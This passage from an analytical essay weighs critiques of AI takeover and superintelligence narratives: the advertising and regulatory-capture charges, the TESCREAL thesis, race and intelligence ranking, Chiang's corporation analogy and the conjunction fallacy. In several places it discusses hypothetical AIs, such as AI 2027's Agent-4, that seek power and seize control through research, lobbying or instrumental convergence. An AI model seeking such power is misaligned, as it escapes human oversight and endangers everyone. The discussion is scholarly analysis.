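- "Implicit indispensability" means describing a future that depends on the company without presenting it as a business. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett concludes that the two men write alike partly because their companies are in the same position. He doesn't accuse them of bad faith or argue that their predictions are wrong. He also acknowledges that close reading cannot show whether anyone believed the essays, and that imitation or market pressure may explain some of the likeness. Barkett answers the objection that Amodei was just hedging, as careful writers do, by saying that Amodei's caveats never narrow the predictions that follow. But Amodei does discuss what limits intelligence,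 including the slowness of experiments and the need for data. Two optimistic essays by technology executives would also probably have much in common even if they weren't about AGI. A comparison with essays by the heads of solar or gene-therapy companies would help test this.

Both essays are also mainly about benefits, so they say little about takeover stories. In his 2024 essay, Amodei explains that he had avoided writing about AI's benefits because AI companies that praise AI "can come off like propagandists". Two years later, critics were saying that his talk of dangers looked like advertising too.

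### Why a warning can confer authority

O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the fullest case that warnings serve the people who issue them. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, observes that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence are building the systems they warn about, and argues that the warnings make them "indispensable". If someone says that a technology could destroy humanity, and that they understand it better than anyone, governments will want to consult them. If they add that somebody less careful will otherwise build it first, they have a reason to raise as much money as they can. And if the danger is urgent and highly technical, there seems to be no time for voters to have a say.

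O'Sullivan's main example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to fire Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candor. Employees who had joined to save humanity threatened to leave unless he came back. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that people drop the language of superintelligence when it conflicts with the interests of capital.

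The episode shows that money and staff loyalty could defeat a board set up to restrain the company. But it is poor evidence that warnings had made Altman powerful, because his power that week came from his employees and Microsoft, which needed his products.

### Four claims that critics run together

O'Sullivan and others often make several charges at once. They are different claims, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

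| Claim | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger talk advertises the product | Executives stress the danger to customers and investors | Executives play it down before a large audience |
| Danger talk distracts from present harms | Concern and money move away from those harms | Concern about both kinds of harm rises together |
| Danger talk invites rules that favor incumbents | Big companies back rules that hurt new rivals most | They back rules that would cost them their own lead |
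| The stories make progress seem inevitable | Executives say that nobody can stop AI | Executives propose ways to slow it down |

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings about AI work as advertising. Richard Seymour makes a harsher version of this argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The implied reasoning is that a machine able to kill everyone must also be able to do routine office work, such as processing invoices.

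In September 2026, two months before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. An executive who used alarm as advertising should have welcomed the question. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), an online post by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to an answer when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Companies may plausibly want to sound powerful without scaring anybody off, but if raising the alarm and playing down the danger both count as advertising, the claim that these stories are advertising no longer predicts much.

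Scott Galloway, who teaches marketing at New York University, sees talk of job losses as advertising for the technology's power and the companies' value. The advertising claim is much more convincing for job losses than for extinction, because many employers would like a smaller payroll and no customer wants extinction. Employers can also use a prediction that AI will do half of entry-level office work to estimate roughly how much they could save. Amodei's later change from "wipe out" to "disrupt" fits the claim less well, though a seller might also soften a pitch that had angered the public.

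The distraction claim is about effects, so it could be true even if no executive intended it. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, argues in a position paper that treating superintelligence as destiny puts it ahead of democratic governance and corporate accountability. It notes that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. O'Sullivan's list of what gets less attention includes warehouse workers whose movements software dictates and content moderators traumatized by what they have to watch. But the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea on readers and found that accounts of extinction did not reduce their concern about present harms. The claim about money remains open, because critics would have to show that the $336 million would otherwise have gone to people like those moderators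 rather than to other causes, such as malaria nets.

The claim about rules has supporters across the political spectrum. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of its regulators. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. Cory Doctorow applies the idea to AI in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), arguing that the American giants would love to stop competing with one another and get protection from China. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), he adds that they lose more money with each generation of models, so a legal halt could rescue them. The libertarian writer Matthew Petti warns in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is concentrating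 the industry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it.

Some evidence supports this view. In autumn 2026 somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company that wanted convenient rules might well write such a bill, but so might one that wanted safety and disliked dealing with fifty state legislatures.

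A warning of danger doesn't by itself favor incumbents. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026), a response to Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the lawyer Preston Byrne remarks that one could just as easily argue for forcing Anthropic to give its models away.

The inevitability claim conflicts with the claim about rules. O'Sullivan says that executives describe AGI as coming "whether we like it or not" so that people stop asking whether anyone should build it. Doctorow says that executives want the government to halt the race. Amodei's September essay called for companies to coordinate and slow down, which is hard to reconcile with wanting people to think that nothing can be done. A critic can hold both views by applying them to different companies, or to the same company in different years, but then has to specify the companies and years.

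### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027*, answered the critics in October. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he says their claims about advertising, distraction and rules are all clearly false.

He argues first that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. In a large 2024 survey of researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Two of the three "godfathers" of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning the public in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Others left the companies to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticize OpenAI, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

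Alexander next argues that the executives had these fears before they had companies. He links to a 62-page record of a debate about AI strategy from October 2013, in which Amodei discussed superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped that AI organizations would cooperate. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win.

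Finally, Alexander says that these plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business plans. His view is plausible, since few companies attract customers by saying that their product may kill them, and a company that asks for strict regulation might have to follow it.

The argument from history is the best of the three. If Amodei wanted laboratories to cooperate before he had one to protect, he didn't invent the idea to protect Anthropic. O'Sullivan's essay even contains another example, Elon Musk's remark that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes", which he wrote in 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI.

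The argument from outside experts is good but less clear-cut than Alexander suggests. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, right after reporting that Hinton had quit Google. Outsiders may also have picked up the fear from the same people and funders as the insiders. Still, the evidence refutes any theory that people worry only because their salaries depend on it. LeCun's case suggests that commercial interest can also lead people to offer reassurance. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the idea that AI safety is a corporate "psyop" because they want AI to stay unregulated.

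### When belief and interest point the same way

Alexander shows that many people are sincere, but a sincere belief can still be useful to a company. Sociologists can describe a story's function without claiming that anyone is lying. Many people worried about AI in 2013, and most of them never ran a company. Those who concluded that they should build AI first, and more safely than others would, had a reason to raise billions of dollars, and investors had a reason to pick them. The industry therefore ends up with leaders whose fears help it raise money.

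People close to the industry describe something similar. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralyzed him when he was at Anthropic. In a second essay, *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) rejects the view that worried companies and employees must stop at once and raise the alarm, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants companies that care about safety to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can spend their lead on safety research at the last moment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a longtime admirer of Alexander, replies that this plan sounds much wiser than open ambition to dominate but is functionally almost the same, since the good guys accelerate in both cases.

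The best evidence about motives therefore comes from cases where people's beliefs conflict with their interests. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares vested. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Within a day, more than a hundred million people had read Coxon's post accusing the laboratories of gambling with people's lives.

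This would be bizarre as advertising for Anthropic. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to coin the term AGI and opposes regulating it, raises a different suspicion in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", but says that Coxon belonged to an organized movement before he took either job, and that the movement ran the publicity. That may be so, and a good publicity campaign would help to explain the hundred million readers. Coxon's earlier membership would also mean that his fear came before his salary, as Alexander says of Amodei's. But the resignation doesn't show that the people who stayed and kept their shares are sincere, though under Alexander's plan some of them may be staying because they are afraid.

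On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making sure that AI does what people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

A company that cared only about winning would not volunteer for a six-week training delay, and a plot to bind rivals by law would not require it to go first. But the sacrifice may be tiny. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is little to give up for a reputation for restraint. The timing is also ambiguous, since the announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei should have spoken earlier if he wanted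 to impress buyers with his caution, but waiting made sense if he feared that a delay would put them off. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, written the day before the announcement, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when the time comes to pause and work on safety. A pause that let a competitor overtake it would be much better evidence of what the company values.

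## The view that the stories carry one social group's values

A company's interests can shape a story about AI, and so can its writers' backgrounds. Many of the best-known writers on superintelligence know one another, have read the same blogs and, by most accounts, are disproportionately white, male and well-off. Some critics argue that these writers have mistaken their own hopes and fears for everybody's. For evidence, some trace the history of the movements around the AI laboratories, others study how people have used the idea of intelligence to rank one another, and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang looks at how technology companies behave.

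### The TESCREAL thesis

The historical argument comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who helped expose racial bias in facial recognition, and Émile Torres, a former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* In a paper published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, they wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build AGI. They concluded that the values behind much of this effort go back to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute.

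The acronym TESCREAL covers seven movements. The definitions below come mostly from Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.

| Movement | Central idea | One link to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should extend human abilities and lifespans | Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 |
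| Extropianism | People should settle space and become many kinds of posthuman mind | Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote on its mailing list in the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon | Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 |
| Cosmism (modern) | Nearly the same as extropianism | Ben Goertzel wrote its manifesto and was research director at the Singularity Institute |
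| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better | Yudkowsky founded its main forum, LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good | Its Oxford organization shared offices with Bostrom's institute |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Effective altruists at Oxford did much to develop it |

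These links are real, and they involve the same few people. The Singularity Institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Money also connects the movements to the laboratories. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded a lot of research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first investment round. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud, led the second.

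Gebru and Torres also trace these ideologies to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes the two waves of eugenics they describe. In the first, in the early twentieth century, governments sterilized people they judged unfit. In the second, genetic technology offered parents a choice over their own children's traits. Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as part of this second wave. One link between transhumanism and eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

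A movement's historical links to eugenicists are weak evidence on their own that its ideas are eugenic. Huxley was also the first head of UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", gave statisticians the idea of correlation. Few people would call wildlife conservation or the use of correlation eugenic. The critics have to find eugenic ideas in the later movements themselves to show that the connection matters.

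*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a survey of writing on existential risk and effective altruism by the artist and researcher Dejan Grba, collects several examples of racist and eugenicist ideas. In 1996 Bostrom, then a student, wrote on the Extropians' mailing list that white people were more intelligent than black people, and used a racial slur. He apologized in 2023 and repudiated the email, but Grba objects that he never withdrew the claim. Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risks also lists "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenicist worry that less intelligent people will have more children, although the essay adds that faster changes would probably overtake such a slow process. These examples are good evidence about Bostrom and about what one mailing list tolerated in 1996, but poor evidence about somebody who joined effective altruism in 2020 to buy malaria nets.

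*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the thesis to AI safety as a whole. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, it argues that the "humanity" these movements hope to liberate is an idea of Man that leaves out Black and other marginalized people. The charge fits the utopias better than the disasters. It is fair to ask who gets into a posthuman paradise and who decided what it would be like. But in the race ending of *AI 2027*, almost everybody dies, and preventing that would help marginalized people too.

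### From shared membership to shared motive

The most ambitious part of the thesis is its explanation of why people build AGI. Globaia notes, in a simplified guide to the paper, that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI. Limiting the claim in this way is sensible, but it is still a causal claim and needs its own evidence.

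People with no connection to the seven movements don't seem much less interested in AGI, which counts against the claim that the movements drive its pursuit. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer project on making machines simulate every feature of intelligence, two years before Huxley's essay and decades before most of the movements existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek also says its goal is AGI, and Microsoft had an obvious commercial reason to invest in OpenAI. The movements probably matter most in explaining why a few founders took AGI seriously when many researchers found the subject embarrassing.

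James Hughes, a sociologist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, think the thesis is guilt by association. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argue that the critics have grouped together philosophies with incompatible principles and blamed the result on a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They discussed TESCREAL again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Hughes has a stake in the dispute because he once ran the World Transhumanist Association. He is also a counterexample to the thesis, since he is a left-wing transhumanist who wants everyone to have access to enhancement.

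Calling Gebru and Torres's argument a conspiracy theory seems unfair, since they cite published books and open memberships, and people who share ideas can act alike without plotting. But the complaint about association is partly right. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist, although Gebru and Torres associate him with them.

Brennan offers a more modest version of the thesis that is easier to defend. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both believe that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would find the two parties very similar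 because both accept elections and free speech. The acronym can help outsiders see such background assumptions, but Brennan objects that Torres treats them as a creed, as if everyone who held one of the beliefs held all of them. Truthdig reports that Andreessen used the label himself for a while, including the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

Torres responds to the point about disagreement in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), calling these quarrels "family disputes", which can be vicious even between people who share almost everything else. In the same article, the philosopher Seth Lazar calls the framework "highly polemical" and objects that it ignores other strands in the history of AI.

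The family metaphor describes the quarrels well, but it doesn't support the claim about motive. If the same values lead Andreessen to speed AI up and Yudkowsky to try to stop it, those values can't explain why anybody builds it. Torres also favors a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is much closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is. Goertzel, the only person in the table who has written a cosmist manifesto, opposes regulating AGI.

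Two pieces of history support Gebru and Torres here. Yudkowsky's institute originally set out to build a superintelligence, so the hopes in the bundle once gave him a motive to build. He later changed his mind about the danger but kept most of his other beliefs. *Whose Safety?* also points out that the threat of apocalypse has encouraged some people to try to build AGI first. But a person could do that to beat a less careful rival, without wanting to be posthuman.

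### Values inside the definitions

A forecast can carry values whatever its author's motives, because someone has to decide what counts as a disaster. Grba makes this point about the term "existential risk". Bostrom's definition covers extinction, but also a permanent failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. If people ended war and poverty, looked after the planet, and never went much beyond today's technology, many would call that a success, but the definition would class it as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. The term is a clear example of one group's preferences becoming part of a technical definition.

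The values matter even more once people start multiplying. Expected value is the value of an outcome times its probability. In a 2013 paper Bostrom estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would then save, on average,

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million people. No malaria charity can compete with that. Someone who thinks that a person who never comes into existence has lost nothing would reject the calculation entirely, and so would someone who thinks that nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities.

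However, the AI takeover story doesn't depend on counting future people. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing the eight billion people alive now, the expected toll is 800 million. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect the danger soon, and that no significant number have reorganized their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. On that reading, Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about the factual question of how dangerous AI is, and philosophy matters much less to their dispute than either side's rhetoric suggests.

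Grba is less convincing on why a superintelligence would be dangerous. He writes that software with a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom would agree, but he argues that an AI with almost any goal might seek power as a means to it. Grba also objects to a proposal in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones while officials watch for dangerous behavior, and he is right to find it alarming. Bostrom said it might be necessary if an invention ever let small groups destroy civilization, but a person who cared more about liberty would have spent longer on the alternatives.

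Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, makes a broader case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks that technology billionaires, transhumanists and many effective altruists share an ideology of technological salvation that reduces social problems to engineering problems, makes a company's endless growth look like a moral duty, and offers an escape from every limit, including death. Unlike most critics of these movements, Becker also checks the science. For example, he points out that Earth was more habitable just after the impact of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs than Mars is today, so a Mars colony would be a terrible safeguard against disaster on Earth.

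Becker first gives reasons to think that a story is wrong and then asks why rich people like it, which seems like the right order. But the reasons have to apply to the story in question. Radiation on Mars is a problem for people who want to live there, but it wouldn't stop an AI from doing research on Earth. Becker is also right that exponential trends such as Moore's law eventually end, but progress in AI could end below human ability or far above it.

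### Intelligence as a way of ranking people

Nearly all of these stories rank minds on a single scale, on which machines overtake people. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave argues that men, colonial powers and the professional classes have long used claims about superior intelligence to justify ruling others. He thinks this history has affected the stories. People who grow up with the idea that the more intelligent are entitled to rule will tend to expect a more intelligent machine to rule them, and those who have ranked highest have the most to lose.

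Cave and Dihal (2020) observe in *The Whiteness of AI* that robots and AI systems usually look or sound White. Sophia, a humanoid robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen, has a White woman's face. White actors play the Terminator and Ava in *Ex Machina*, and voice the bodiless computers in *2001* and *Her*. Sometimes the choice is deliberate. When an Apple employee working on speech recognition for Siri asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market".

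Experiments show that people see robots as having a race. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues changed the color of a humanoid robot to match the skin of Black and White people in photographs. Between 53 and 70 percent of participants assigned the robot to the matching race, while only 7 to 20 percent chose "does not apply". Another study examined online comments about three female androids. The Black and Asian ones attracted more than twice as many dehumanizing comments as the White one.

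Cave and Dihal offer three explanations for why intelligent machines are portrayed as White. The first is that White designers may treat White as the default. But White authors have often made their aliens non-White, as with Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, so Cave and Dihal think a default can't fully explain the pattern. The second is that White audiences associate intelligence, professional work and power with White people, and therefore imagine an intelligent machine as White. The third is that a White robot servant completes a fantasy of leisure in which people of color aren't needed even as servants.

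The comparison with aliens is clever and makes the second explanation plausible. The third is much more speculative, and the authors say that all three need more investigation. Some of the evidence is also thin. When they searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence", only four of the top results showed anything human-like, two with White hands and two with white robots. White plastic is also common on kitchen appliances, so a robot's colour may not indicate race. For films, the natural comparison is with human leads in the same years, most of whom were also White. *Ex Machina* has an Asian android, Kyoko, who works as a silent servant, which fits the authors' account of hierarchy but complicates their account of whiteness. *More than Skin Deep* (Park, 2021) argues that the analysis needs to consider gender alongside race.

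Agent-5 in *AI 2027* has no face, so we can't learn much about written forecasts from pictures of robots. Cave's argument about rank is more relevant to these forecasts. Vinge compared people to rabbits, and Bostrom compared them to gorillas. Both comparisons might remind a reader of empire, but gorillas depend on people because people can plan, cooperate and make tools, which would be true even if Europe had never colonized anyone.

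A better objection is that a forecaster who assumes the most intelligent party always wins may have believed colonial powers' own account of their success. Those powers said they ruled because they were more intelligent, but they won with ships, guns, money and diseases. The cleverest people in a country also seldom run it. To avoid equating intelligence with power, a takeover story has to specify which abilities would produce power. *AI 2027* does this fairly well, since its AIs win through research, lobbying and robot factories.

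The same ranking may affect the end-of-work story. Cave and Dihal point out that public debate concentrates on the threat to white-collar professionals, although marginalized groups are likely to suffer more. Amodei's prediction about entry-level office jobs received a great deal of attention from journalists, who do office jobs themselves. But the focus also has a technical reason, because language models are much better at office tasks such as writing reports than at physical work such as cleaning hotel rooms.

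### Crawford on who is afraid

Kate Crawford, an AI researcher then at Microsoft, argued in her 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that the worry about superintelligence was a distraction from discrimination that was already happening. Her examples included a Google app that labeled photographs of Black people as gorillas, and camera software that misread Asian people as blinking. The most serious was a program that courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit further crimes. ProPublica had found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants.

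In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford concluded from this that the loudest voices sounding the alarm were affluent white men, and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a stronger version of this criticism from other AI ethicists, who say that elites can expect AI not to harm them unless it harms everyone else first.

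Crawford's examples show that the harms were real, but not why anyone feared superintelligence, and she qualifies her explanation with "perhaps". It works best as an account of how people rank their worries. Two people might agree that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the one who will never be misjudged by court software has fewer other things to worry about. So wealth could change how high a person ranks extinction without changing how likely they think it is. Wealth could also make people less afraid of AI. Andreessen, who is rich and white, says there is nothing to fear.

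### Superintelligence as a corporation

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (BuzzFeed News, December 2017), Chiang says that technology companies already behave like an AI that Musk once described. That AI is built to pick strawberries, but it keeps improving itself until it covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields and destroys civilization as a side effect. Chiang says that technology companies likewise pursue growth with no regard for the consequences and try to destroy their competitors. Facebook's motto was "Move fast and break things", and when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans.

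Chiang thinks that the fear is sincere and that its content comes from the people who feel it. If it were a trick to distract people from the power of technology companies, he says, Mark Zuckerberg ought to be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was complacent. In his view, a superintelligence could just as well be a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in proofs that nobody understands. People in Silicon Valley imagined a ruthless monopolist because that was the kind of success they knew. In a 2021 interview quoted in The New York Times' *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We’re Not Talking About*, he said more generally that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism".

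Chiang's argument depends on the claim that every form of superintelligence is equally reasonable to imagine. Bostrom's argument that power is useful for almost any goal is a reason to doubt this. Even a superintelligence interested only in mathematics might seek control of the rest of the planet for its calculations. Bostrom's argument may be a bad one, but Chiang would have to show that before treating the kind of superintelligence people imagine as evidence of their character.

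His one direct objection is that an AI clever enough to defeat humanity should also be clever enough to step back and ask whether strawberry fields everywhere are a good idea. Scott Alexander answered in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that understanding what people value is different from caring about it. The people who make up Facebook know that users enjoy time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Both companies and AIs can pursue a target hard while ignoring everything else, and Alexander thinks this real similarity explains the resemblance better than projection does. He adds that resemblances are easy to find. One could equally say, for example, that star physicists invented black holes because they were used to sucking up all the university's resources.

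Chiang's comparison may even make the takeover story more plausible. If companies full of decent people can do harm because they are pursuing a numerical target, then a system can be capable and lack what Chiang calls insight. A company under pressure to grow might also train an AI carelessly. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI*, written for a socialist magazine, treats capitalism and extinction as connected dangers and urges the left to take both seriously.

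### Believers outside the movements

Alexander also objects to Chiang on historical grounds. The modern theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time. Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the billionaires did. Chalmers's endorsement is less independent than it appears, because he first presented his singularity paper at a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized.

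Older cases provide a clearer test of the TESCREAL thesis. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. I. J. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. None of them worked in Silicon Valley, and effective altruism, longtermism and the rationalist movement did not yet exist, so the TESCREAL thesis can't explain where they got their ideas. Cave's argument could still apply to them, because all three were highly educated men who valued intelligence.

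People with very little in common now fear superintelligence. In October 2025 the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama, all signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which has close ties to the movements that Gebru and Torres describe, organized the statement. The signers may therefore have picked up the fear from those movements, but Bannon seems unlikely to share their hope of a posthuman future in space.

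## The view that the stories meet psychological needs

Psychological critics explain the appeal of AI stories by wishes and habits of thought that nearly everybody shares. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry have little in common politically, but both face death and an uncertain future, and both presumably want their lives to matter. Critics have proposed several mechanisms, which are useful to distinguish because each implies a different prediction about who will believe what.

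### Projecting ambition onto machines

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has made the best-known argument of this kind. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. He defines intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, and this ability doesn't come with any particular end. Humans have both intelligence and a drive for power because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers design AI for their own purposes, so it need not have that drive. Pinker says people who expect an intelligent tool to develop an "alpha-male lust for domination" are projecting one human type onto a machine. He discussed whether intelligence brings a desire for power again in a November 2026 interview for Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026).

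In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an online discussion among people who work on AI risk, admirers of Pinker's books complain that he has missed the argument. They cite "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But Pinker's own premise is very close to the orthogonality thesis, so both sides accept that a clever machine need not want to rule. They disagree about whether a machine that wants something else, such as more computing power for its research, would take control to get it.

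If projection produced the takeover stories, the AIs in them should enjoy being in charge, and the readers who care most about rank should be the most frightened. Film villains often fit the first prediction. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* doesn't, since it shows no interest in anyone's submission. But its ancestor Agent-4 wants growth and influence, which makes it sound like an ambitious executive. A critic could reasonably ask how much of that came from the training process and how much from the writers. The prediction about readers would be easy to test with a standard questionnaire on attitudes to social hierarchy.

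### The pull of a detailed story

A different explanation concerns how people judge probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then be broken off. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a break in relations that follows an invasion is still a break in relations. This mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, happens because added details make a story easier to imagine while making it less likely.

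Suppose, for example, that AI has a 10 percent chance of seizing control by 2035. Suppose also that, if it does, there is a 40 percent chance that a race between America and China came first, and that in such a case there is a 25 percent chance that it uses biological weapons. The chance of the whole story is then

0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.01,

or 1 percent. A reader who finds the 1 percent story more convincing than the bare 10 percent claim has committed the fallacy.

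Pinker also complains, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that people who worry about AI lay out a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". If each of five assumptions is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about a third. A reader who accepts each step may feel much surer of the conclusion than that.

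This is a good reason to distrust how convincing a scenario feels, but not to dismiss the general claim. In the example above, the story has only a 1 percent chance of happening, but AI has a 10 percent chance of seizing control because it could do so in many other ways. A sceptic who finds the drones hunting survivors in *AI 2027* absurd and concludes that no takeover will happen makes the opposite mistake. A one-third probability is also very high when the outcome is that everybody dies.

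If the fallacy applies here, people who read *AI 2027* will rate its specific sequence of events as more likely than other people, shown only a single sentence, rate a takeover by any route. Researchers could test this in an afternoon. They could also try it with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the chapter arguing that AI would have alien motives, Yudkowsky and Soares use a dialogue between two imaginary creatures watching the Earth, then a longer series of sketches about an invented company called Galvanic and its AI, Mink. Parables can explain an argument well, but they can also persuade readers of claims that need evidence.

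Frightening details may also make a story easier to believe. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* reports an experiment in which 977 people believed statements about hazards more readily than statements about benefits, with average ratings of 4.59 and 4.16. The gap was a little over half a standard deviation, which is substantial for an effect of this kind. It suggests that people will believe a takeover story more readily than an equally good story about cured diseases. The same bias would also favor warnings about nuclear war, vaccines and tap water, so it can't explain why anyone settles on AI. It may also be sensible, since ignoring a true warning usually does more harm than heeding a false one.

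### Uncertainty, importance and death

Matthew Billet, a social psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that beliefs about the end of the world can help people cope with uncertainty, but only if they think that they have a personal part to play and that a utopia will follow. People who believe both can tolerate threats that distress others.

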